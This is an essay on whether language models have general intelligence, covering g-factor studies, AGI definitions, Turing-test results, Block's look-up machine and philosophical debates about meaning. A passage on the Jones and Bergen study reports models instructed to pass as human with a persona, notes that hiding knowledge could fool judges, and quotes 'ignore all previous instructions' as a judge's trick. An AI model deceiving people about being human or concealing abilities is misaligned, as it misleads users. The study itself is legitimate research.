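People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and several studies have found the same pattern in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

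Later studies found even stronger factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

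The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it put GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The index is useful for tracking progress, but it is not further evidence of a general factor, because it places all models on a single scale to begin with.

Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Some of the tests Ilić and Gignac used had more than a thousand questions, too many for a person to answer without getting tired, and long tests give more consistent scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather similar. None covered spatial ability, and the two history tests correlated at 0.97.

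The general factor in language models resembled the human one more than the narrower abilities did. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Fitting these four factors to the data produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they abandoned that structure. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. Better tests might change this result, since none of the 12 they used was a pure test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

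### Why the scores rise together

A town library with many law books usually has many chemistry books too, because it has a large budget. If somebody counted the books on ten subjects in a thousand libraries, the counts would correlate, and a statistician would find a strong general factor that reflected money and shelf space. Similarly, a language model that cost more to train tends to have seen more text about both law and chemistry, and to have more weights to store what it learns.

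In Ilić and Gignac's sample, larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of weights. The models ranged from roughly 100 million weights to 238 billion, whereas the brains of healthy adults seldom differ in size by even a factor of two. So a general factor across models may largely reflect differences in size that hardly exist among people.

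Release dates also matter, because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that the date accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on a benchmark of school arithmetic problems and 72% on one of advanced science questions. If the two benchmarks had nothing in common except this trend, their correlation would still be

√(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58

which is higher than the usual correlation between two mental tests in people. When Krakauer removed the trend from all five benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Something besides the date must therefore link the scores. It could be a shared ability to reason, but models released in the same month can also differ in size, in training data and in how hard their makers worked on the benchmarks.

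Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. He calls the result provisional. Four models is a very small sample, and with only four the first factor's share can't be less than a third, even if the scores are random.

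He also reports that once he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of this follows from the calculation itself and need not reflect a trade-off between abilities. All five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others, which makes the average correlation about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The positive correlations that remained, between hard mathematics and advanced science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative because they suggest that these pairs draw on something in common.

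Sühr and colleagues point out that developers use circular reasoning to defend new benchmarks. Developers argue that a new benchmark measures intelligence on the grounds that models that do well on it also do well on older ones. But if the older benchmarks mainly measure the amount of training, this correlation is evidence that the new one does too.

Nobody knows exactly what causes g in people either, and it would be wrong to call the general factor in models an illusion. But psychologists have connected g with other things, such as success at school and work, and we can't assume that the factor in models has the same connections. With models, researchers have the advantage of being able to experiment on the causes. Sühr and colleagues suggest giving models the same additional training on a task before testing them, so that differences in preparation matter less. If the general factor then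 shrank greatly, those differences would have accounted for a large part of it.

### Intelligence or achievement

Working out 17 × 24 for the first time shows an ability that reciting a memorised answer does not. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) build this difference into their definitions in *Defining intelligence*. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses computational algorithms. Doing well on familiar tasks counts as achievement, or as expertise if the performance is good enough.

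"Maximal" means that a clever person who is too bored to try is still intelligent. The requirement of novelty matters more. A proper intelligence test should contain problems the test-taker has never seen, and ideally she shouldn't know what kind to expect. Developers train language models on much of the text on the internet, including textbooks and old examinations, so a question that is new to a pupil may have been in a model's training data. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence pointed more to artificial achievement and expertise than to artificial intelligence. Ilić and Gignac left the question open, so they called what they had found a general factor of "ability".

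The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for the computer. In the harder version, its programmers could not add information or methods after seeing what the tests required, so the computer would have to organise its information without their help.

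But novelty comes in degrees. Nearly every sentence is new in that nobody has written those exact words before, and nearly every mathematical proof uses familiar methods. Gignac and Szodorai would need to say how different a problem has to be to count as new. Their conclusion is also somewhat dated. A model that helps to prove a theorem mathematicians had failed to prove for fifty years can't have memorised the proof. It may have combined methods it learned in training, but mathematicians do that too, and nobody calls their new theorems mere achievement. A good score on a law exam could still be mere achievement.

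Gignac and Szodorai also use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in an unusual way. They want the term to describe the common variation in the performance of AI systems, as "general intelligence" does among people. In this sense, even a collection of very weak models could exhibit AGI. Most people who argue about AGI mean a level of ability and want to know whether a particular system has reached it.

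### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set such a level in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and proficiency of its cognitive abilities. They take the list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how scores on human tests vary together. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows.

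| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition helpfully names its comparison class. A model doesn't have to match the combined knowledge of all experts, and it doesn't need a body, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this precision but finds one ambiguity, since Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

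The total is harder to defend than the individual scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories. It still gets 9 points for speed, but he doubts that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more broadly that adding up the scores lets a high score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying them would be no better, because GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its total zero. A brilliant surgeon who developed severe amnesia would also get zero, although few people would say she had no intelligence left.

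The score of zero also depends on whether the test is given to the model alone or to a product that saves notes about its users. Reynolds regards such additions as a way of faking memory. One could equally say that the product has a memory and the model doesn't, just as a company can keep records that none of its employees remembers.

A deeper difficulty is measurement invariance, or whether a test measures the same thing in people and in models. Hendrycks and colleagues want to find out whether AI systems have the abilities that underlie human cognition, not just whether they can complete the tasks. Repeating a list of digits is a good test of working memory in people because the digits are gone once the examiner has read them out. A model that receives the list as text can use attention to look back at it, so a right answer would not show that the model had the limited mental workspace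 that the task measures in people. This matters a great deal if the scores are supposed to describe the system's mind, but hardly at all if the tasks are only a checklist of useful things a system can do.

### Strong mathematics and weaker games

Newer, stronger models than GPT-5 also have uneven abilities. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4. The best score on the original version was about 5% in July 2025. Yet Astra scored only 62.7% in the Standard harness on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve.

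We would be astonished if a woman who could solve nearly all the problems in Tier 4 couldn't work out the rules of a simple game. Our expectation rests on experience with people, in whom these abilities tend to go together. Astra's results show that we can't rely on it for language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of uneven profile strange intelligence.

Astra scored almost perfectly on the games when the software kept more of its earlier reasoning, so its results don't show that it could do research mathematics but not learn games. People use the same memory for a long proof and for a game, so tests made for them rarely need to separate reasoning from keeping track of moves.

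### Borrowing from research on babies and animals

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we don't yet have adequate methods for measuring cognition in machines. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" because it works by mechanisms unlike ours. She proposes adapting the methods that psychologists have long used to study babies and animals, who can't explain themselves. She cites Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, as one warning.

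To test whether a baby who can't yet answer questions knows that a toy behind a screen still exists, a psychologist can drop the screen to show the toy still there in one event and gone in another, and measure how long the baby looks each time. If babies look longer when the toy is gone, they may have expected to see it. But they may also prefer looking at an empty stage, so she needs a control in which the stage is empty for an ordinary reason.

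Researchers can study language models in a similar way, by measuring the probabilities they give to different words instead of asking them questions. Millière and Buckner describe a test that begins "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because "keys" is plural, but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" a higher probability. Many experiments of this kind suggest that current models follow the grammar. In one study, researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs stood next to each other. The models still matched verbs to their subjects when many words separated the two, so they can't have been copying such sentences from their training.

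Controls can also reveal when a model is right for the wrong reason. If the correct answer in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a researcher can remove the questions, show the model only the answer options and see whether it still beats chance. This is much like Pfungst's experiment with questioners who didn't know the answer. The researcher can also change the names, the numbers or the order of the options. If the score then falls sharply, the model had probably relied on something other than the structure of the problem, or had seen the original questions in training.

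Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Millière and Buckner stress that a model may pass a test without the competence the test is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently failed in this second way in some of the ARC-AGI-3 games, when the software discarded its reasoning. A defender of language models could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on the circumstances, as Macphail could with goldfish, unless researchers change the circumstances one at a time.

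Such experiments are easier with language models than with babies. A baby gets bored after a few trials and remembers the earlier ones, whereas a researcher can start the same model afresh thousands of times. Researchers still need to test people on the altered problems, because people also make more mistakes on reworded versions of familiar puzzles. A drop in a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how large the drop is in people.

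## Whether intelligent behaviour is evidence of intelligence in a machine

Even a carefully controlled test only records what a system does, so someone could accept every result and still deny that the system is intelligent. Alan Turing tried to get around this difficulty in his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He started from the question "Can machines think?" but didn't want to answer it by surveying how people use "machine" and "think", so he replaced it with a game.

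In the game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a computer took the man's place. In what is now called the Turing test, the interrogator usually compares a computer with a person and tries to pick out the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

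Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which tests whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". But he did not claim that a machine that passed would be intelligent, as Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?*. He called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and expected that people would come to speak of machines as thinking.

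Others have drawn firmer conclusions from a machine's passing the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the view that passing is evidence of a mind from the view that it is logically sufficient for one. If passing is only evidence, an unintelligent machine might still pass, as a weak student might pass an oral examination by luck, but the second view rules this out. Failing proves little on either view, because an intelligent machine's style might reveal that it is a machine.

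### The argument from equal standards

The *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues treats behaviour as evidence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Humans are paradigm cases of general intelligence.
2. We infer that other people have it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
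3. We should apply the same standard to machines.
4. The best current language models meet that standard.

They conclude that these models have general intelligence, by which they mean more than superficial ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Easwaran questioned whether humans have general intelligence, but most critics accept that they do and dispute the comparison with machines.

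Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence in the article. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues think the best models have reached the expert level. They don't require the superhuman level, because almost no humans reach it, and they point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

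They also argue that intelligence doesn't require several things critics say models lack. A disembodied alien who spoke to us by radio could be intelligent without moving anything. An oracle that answered only when asked could be intelligent without setting its own goals. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year, so slow learning doesn't count against a model either.

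The chess example is the weakest, because it shows that the two masters play equally well, not that they are equally intelligent. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, so on his definition the faster learner would be more intelligent. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objects similarly to the examples of the alien and the oracle. Conner suggests that both may be intelligent, but that *general* intelligence might still require forming new goals in new situations.

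### How GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test

The best-known evidence for the Turing-test level is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which comes from the university where Chen and his colleagues work. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. The interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a computer program, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

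Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them background information such as recent news. In some games, they also told the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. The table shows how often interrogators took each program for the human.

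| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the actual humans when it was told to adopt a persona that was shy and used slang. Even without the persona, they identified it correctly only 64% of the time, within the limit Turing predicted. But GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so if the score measured intelligence, the persona instruction would have doubled the model's intelligence. ELIZA also scored about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system.

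The interrogators' questions partly explain this. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their choices by the style of the messages or the flow of the conversation. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness *not* knowing something, so a model could do better by hiding what it knew. The 73% is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could imitate a young person in a short chat, but weak evidence that it could reason. Chen and his colleagues' argument therefore depends mainly on the expert-level evidence.

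Interrogators did better when they said something strange to see how the witness would respond, or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Rapaport similarly distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation, from experts, who probe for weaknesses. Time may matter too. Temtsin (2025) set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants took more than five minutes to decide. However, Temtsin tested GPT-4, an older model, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the extra time.

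### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asks whether a system that would reply sensibly to anything anybody might type must be intelligent. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that we can perfectly tell sensible replies from silly ones, so better judges would not satisfy him.

Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, a machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as the programmers do, but they did all the thinking in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

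Block doesn't require the processing to be like ours. In another of his examples, Martians write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent. His look-up machine is unintelligent because it only looks things up, not because it lacks a human brain.

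Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply to every possible input. If the judge types a hundred words in an hour and has just ten sensible choices for each word, the programmers need replies to 10<sup>100</sup> different inputs, and the visible universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper arguing that no machine that only memorises answers could pass the Turing test. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that something can give good answers without being intelligent.

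Maudlin is right if the question is whether good answers *guarantee* intelligence, but the size of Block's machine matters a lot if they are only evidence of it. A real machine that answers well can't be Block's, so it must produce its answers in some other way. Gilestro similarly points out that Llama 3.1 70B can't have stored all of its training text, which was some 30 to 100 times larger than its weights of about 140 gigabytes. The model can still have memorised particular passages and test questions, and compression alone doesn't require understanding, since ordinary file-compression programs have none.

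*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, isn't intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour reveals this, not its inner workings. Answering Block would take a more telling difference in behaviour than ignorance of recent events. The reply has some appeal because a table written last year can't include the winner of yesterday's match, but a prisoner without a newspaper wouldn't know the winner either, and we wouldn't call her unintelligent.

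### Knowing where an answer came from

Maudlin's main objection is that we rely on more than behaviour when we judge people. If a woman without a phone solves a difficult puzzle, we also know that she has a human brain and that human brains solve such puzzles by thinking. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell us that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be enough if we knew that a company had spent years making artificial apples and might have put some on the shelf. Similarly, Maudlin says, it isn't biased to demand more evidence from a machine that engineers built to write as people do.

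This is a good objection to applying exactly the same standard to people and machines. Psychologists use short tests on people because they already know a lot about how people's abilities go together. But it doesn't follow that language models lack intelligence. Maudlin goes further and says that language models *prove* that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

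Gilestro imagines that we recovered the same language model from an alien space probe, without knowing how it was made. He expects many people would then be more willing to call it intelligent. Maudlin could accept this, because he thinks aliens would probably have evolved somewhat as we did. But that would be a reason to attribute intelligence to the aliens, and not necessarily to their software. Gilestro agrees that a system's history is evidence, but asks how much weight it should still have after researchers have examined the system's behaviour and internal workings.

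They also disagree about what to look for in the workings. Maudlin thinks we attribute intelligence to others when we believe they do something "appropriately similar" to what we do. Block's example of the Martians suggests that the similarity can be quite loose. A model might solve an equation by steps no person would take and still work out the answer, which Block's machine never does.

### How strong the evidence is

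Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. If B is some behaviour and I is the hypothesis that the system is intelligent, then

odds after seeing B = odds before × P(B | I) / P(B | not I)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the system would behave this way if it were intelligent, and the bottom is the probability that it would do so if it weren't.

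Suppose you start with odds of 1 to 10 that a machine is intelligent, or about 9%, and that an intelligent machine would behave in a certain way with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Probability without intelligence | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 900 | 90 to 1 | about 99% |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1 to 5 | about 17% |

The same behaviour is overwhelming evidence of intelligence in one case and slight evidence in the other only because an unintelligent machine would be much less likely to behave that way in the first case.

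Training on human text makes it more likely that a machine without intelligence would behave intelligently. In 1950, a machine that wrote a thoughtful letter to a widow would have been astonishing, because nobody knew how to get such a letter out of a machine that couldn't think. A modern language model has trained on a vast amount of human writing, including letters of sympathy, and people have then rewarded it for replies they like. It could plausibly write a good letter even if it had no intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to evaluate a system with the same tests used to build it.

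Salvaggio's point is strongest for conversation and familiar kinds of writing. Training makes an unintelligent model much more likely to write a letter of sympathy, but it does less to help it find a new proof, because there was no such proof to imitate. So we need to estimate how likely each kind of behaviour is without intelligence. If a system can learn to reason from examples of people reasoning, training may also have made the model intelligent, and we should start with higher odds that it is. Salvaggio gives a good reason to distrust the appearance of intelligence, but he doesn't give any for thinking that training can produce only the appearance.

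Chen and his colleagues say that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates. How fast it accumulates depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose that a model succeeds at ten tasks, and that each success is twice as likely if the model is intelligent as if it is not, a ratio of 2. If the successes are independent, both for intelligent and for unintelligent systems, the combined ratio is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, which is very strong evidence. But if the tasks are ten letters of sympathy, an unintelligent model that could write one could probably write the rest, and the combined ratio would still be close to 2. A letter, a working computer program and a new proof together are better evidence than ten letters, though training on human text may have helped with all three.

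### Whether approximation is enough

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that language models only approximate intelligent behaviour, and that Chen and his colleagues confuse "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" of intelligence with intelligence itself. They note that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think this shows that pigeons reason flexibly about anything else. In Block's example, the same arm movements could be someone throwing a ball or doing a dance to get rid of ants.

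They also think Chen and his colleagues have lowered the standard for AGI, which used to require reliable performance in new situations and now seems to require only high scores on many tests. *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, likewise objects that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

They mention medical tests on which models remained accurate when key information was missing but became unreliable after small changes. A model that can diagnose a patient without the information a doctor would need is probably relying on some other clue in the question, so its score is poor evidence that it can reason about medicine.

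Their reason for dismissing proofs of open problems is less convincing. They say such proofs mainly come from searching quickly through existing techniques and recombining them, but mathematicians do that too. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on the hardest part of FrontierMath is also harder to dismiss as a few isolated successes, though they distrust high scores on fixed sets of problems.

Both sides use a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, in which people and six language models judged how reliable news sources were. Quattrociocchi and colleagues emphasise that the models often gave confident verdicts on little evidence, while people withheld judgement. Gilestro emphasises that the models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people, who weren't experts, did no better than chance. He objects that the study treats the models' success as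 an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as merely a different method. These observations are compatible, because good judgement includes both reaching the right verdict and noticing when there is too little evidence for one. The models seem to have been better at the first than at the second.

The word "approximation" also describes how a model learns better than what it has learned. Gilestro cites work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned to add numbers as we add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorised the sums it trained on. With more training it developed a method based on trigonometry, which also worked on sums it hadn't seen. The network ended up with a genuine procedure for adding, though that is far from general intelligence.

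### Explaining a model by its mechanism

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the comparison between people and models is lopsided. We get the concept of intelligence from humans, whose minds we don't yet fully understand, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent. He thinks that establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

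This rule, like the idea that behaviour stops being intelligent once we can explain it, would also apply to people if neuroscience were ever complete. If neuroscientists traced a mathematician's proof from one nerve cell to the next, then under this rule we would no longer have any reason to call her intelligent, although she would be as clever as before.

Vannacci could exempt humans from the rule, because we get the concept of intelligence from them. But suppose engineers build a machine that copies the mathematician's brain cell by cell, and it finds the same proof. Because they know exactly how the machine works, it wouldn't count as intelligent under the rule, although it does just what she does. No ordinary computer could satisfy the rule, because its behaviour always follows from its program, its inputs and any random numbers it draws. Vannacci says AGI isn't impossible in principle,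 but his rule would make it impossible to establish. Morgan's canon was less strict, since it allowed an exception for independent evidence of reasoning.

Vannacci also overstates how much we know. We know that a model predicts tokens, but we seldom know how it arrives at a particular prediction. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's colleagues, tells Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Vannacci grants that the steps are hard to retrace, but without knowing them we can't say whether the known mechanism includes anything that deserves to be called reasoning.

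In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of argument in general. They say that an explanation such as "it's just predicting the next token" rules out a mental explanation only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental explanation is better. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which makes language models.

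Explanations of behaviour in terms of thought and in terms of mechanism are often compatible. "She took an umbrella because she thought it would rain" can be true alongside a full account of what her nerve cells did. Likewise, predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a task in logic. A model is predicting the next word whether it completes the sentence from memory or by reasoning. The two kinds of explanation compete more clearly when a model says that it is in pain, because its training text contained many descriptions of pain, which would lead it to write such things whether or not it felt anything.

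Even when the explanations compete, Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the non-mental one is always better. The explanation "It predicts the next token" fits whatever a model writes, so it doesn't help us predict which problems the model will solve. "It can work out what other people believe" is more informative, because it implies that the model will also succeed on other tasks that require this ability.

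But an informative explanation can also turn out to be false. Grzankowski and colleagues describe an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. This mistake would be predictable if the models were completing familiar text, but surprising if they were reasoning about families. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say "two", although the ark was Noah's.

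So a few errors of this kind don't show that a model can't reason, but a widespread pattern of them would. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this, and defend only the modest view that the way people ordinarily talk gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models. They think further evidence could overturn these attributions, and they are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

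### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that AI systems often succeed and denies that intelligence explains it. When he calls AI "agency without intelligence", he means that a system can act and get results without understanding anything. According to Gilestro, Floridi says that language models can process texts in ways that are often indistinguishable from human work while "lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". Floridi compares the meaning that people find in their replies to the faces that people see in clouds. Gilestro reconstructs his argument like this:

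1. Intelligence requires engaging with meanings.
2. Language models work on the form of texts, not on their meaning.
3. Therefore language models are not intelligent.

Gilestro complains that this makes the conclusion true by definition, since nothing a model did could count against it. He calls such reasoning the "mimicry trap" and regards this argument as its most sophisticated version. He finds the same reasoning in Jefferson's dismissal of Phillis Wheatley.

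The charge is too strong. The conclusion of any valid argument follows from its premises, and that isn't a fault. A biologist can argue that fish breathe with gills, that whales breathe with lungs, and that whales are therefore not fish. This is partly a matter of definition, but anybody can check how whales breathe. Floridi's claim that language models work only on form needs to be open to the same kind of check. Gilestro's more careful complaint is that Floridi never says what observation would show it to be false. If an unintelligent system is just as likely as an intelligent one to produce any given behaviour, the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1, and no behaviour should change the odds that a system is intelligent.

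Researchers have found more inside language models than records of which words tend to occur together. Gilestro describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it a board, but could work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity. So the model had learned something about the game that the moves describe. Floridi could reply that a board position is still form rather than meaning, and that the model doesn't know what a game is. That may be true, but he would then have to say what, apart from being human, would count as engaging with meaning.

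Gilestro asks all such critics to say what a system would have to do before they would call it intelligent. Their criterion should be testable, they should accept it as evidence in humans and animals too, and they should commit to it before seeing the results. He doesn't accuse every sceptic of failing to meet this demand. A sceptic who thinks that meaning requires a connection with perception and action can name evidence that would change her mind. Block can also meet the demand, because we could open his machine and find the table.

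Gilestro's position also depends on a definition. He takes intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, especially new ones, so good enough behaviour in enough environments must count as evidence of it. He offers this definition only as a working one, and it fits how people judge crows and octopuses better than Floridi's does. But he and Floridi could agree about everything a model writes and everything that happens inside it, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

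## Whether a concept fixed by a few cases has an answer for a new one

Further experiments would not end the disagreement between Gilestro and Floridi. The two would still have to ask whether the concept of intelligence, which people learned from humans and a few animals, already either includes or excludes language models, which are so different from both.

The philosopher Mark Wilson invented a similar case in 1982. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* retells Henry Jackman's later version, in which an isolated tribe, the Druids, use the word "ave" for the birds on their island. They have never seen anything else fly, and they believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. When a military aircraft passes overhead, a Druid named Edwin calls it an ave. After it lands, he finds that it isn't alive. He decides that he was wrong to think all aves were living things, and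 that "ave" had always meant something that flies.

Now suppose the aircraft crashes before anybody sees it, and Edwin finds it on the ground. He takes it for an odd kind of house. If he later learns that such things can fly, he decides that "ave" had always meant a bird and that he was wrong to think only aves could fly. In both stories he used the word the same way before the aircraft came, and he thinks he is still using it as he always did. Yet he calls the aircraft an ave in the first story but not in the second, only because he first came across it in a different way.

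People also first encounter language models in different ways. Someone who got sensible advice about a lease from a chatbot may find it natural to call the model "intelligent", while someone who first used one to finish his sentences in an email program may find that absurd. We can't tell from either reaction what the word meant beforehand.

Jackman thinks that what a word means now can depend partly on what speakers do later, a view called temporal externalism. If he is right, whether "intelligent" applies to a language model today could depend on how people talk in 2050. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin could then have meant the same thing all along only if he already had a belief that allowed for events he knew nothing about. Jackman might reply that a word's meaning need not be contained in anyone's beliefs. But a simpler explanation is that "ave" fitted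 both "bird" and "flying thing" before the aircraft came, and Edwin is wrong to think he had always meant one of them.

### Whether intelligence has a hidden nature

New cases sometimes have an answer before anyone knows it. English speakers used to call whales fish. Naturalists found that whales have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young, and Linnaeus classed them as mammals in 1758. It seems that people had been mistaken about whales, not that Linnaeus changed the meaning of "fish".

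*Meaning and Reference* (Putnam 1973) gives the best-known account of how this is possible. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical compound. On his view it isn't water, and it wasn't water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference. People used "water" for whatever had the same nature as the liquid in their own lakes, even though they didn't know what that nature was. If "intelligent" works this way, it applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the people from whom we learned the word. Scientists could then discover that nature and find out whether a language model has it.

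This account works only if the examples share a suitable nature. Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a group whose members share such a nature. Gold is a natural kind, but weeds are not, because gardeners call any plant they don't want a weed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "natural kind" as an honorific for the groups that successful classifications pick out.

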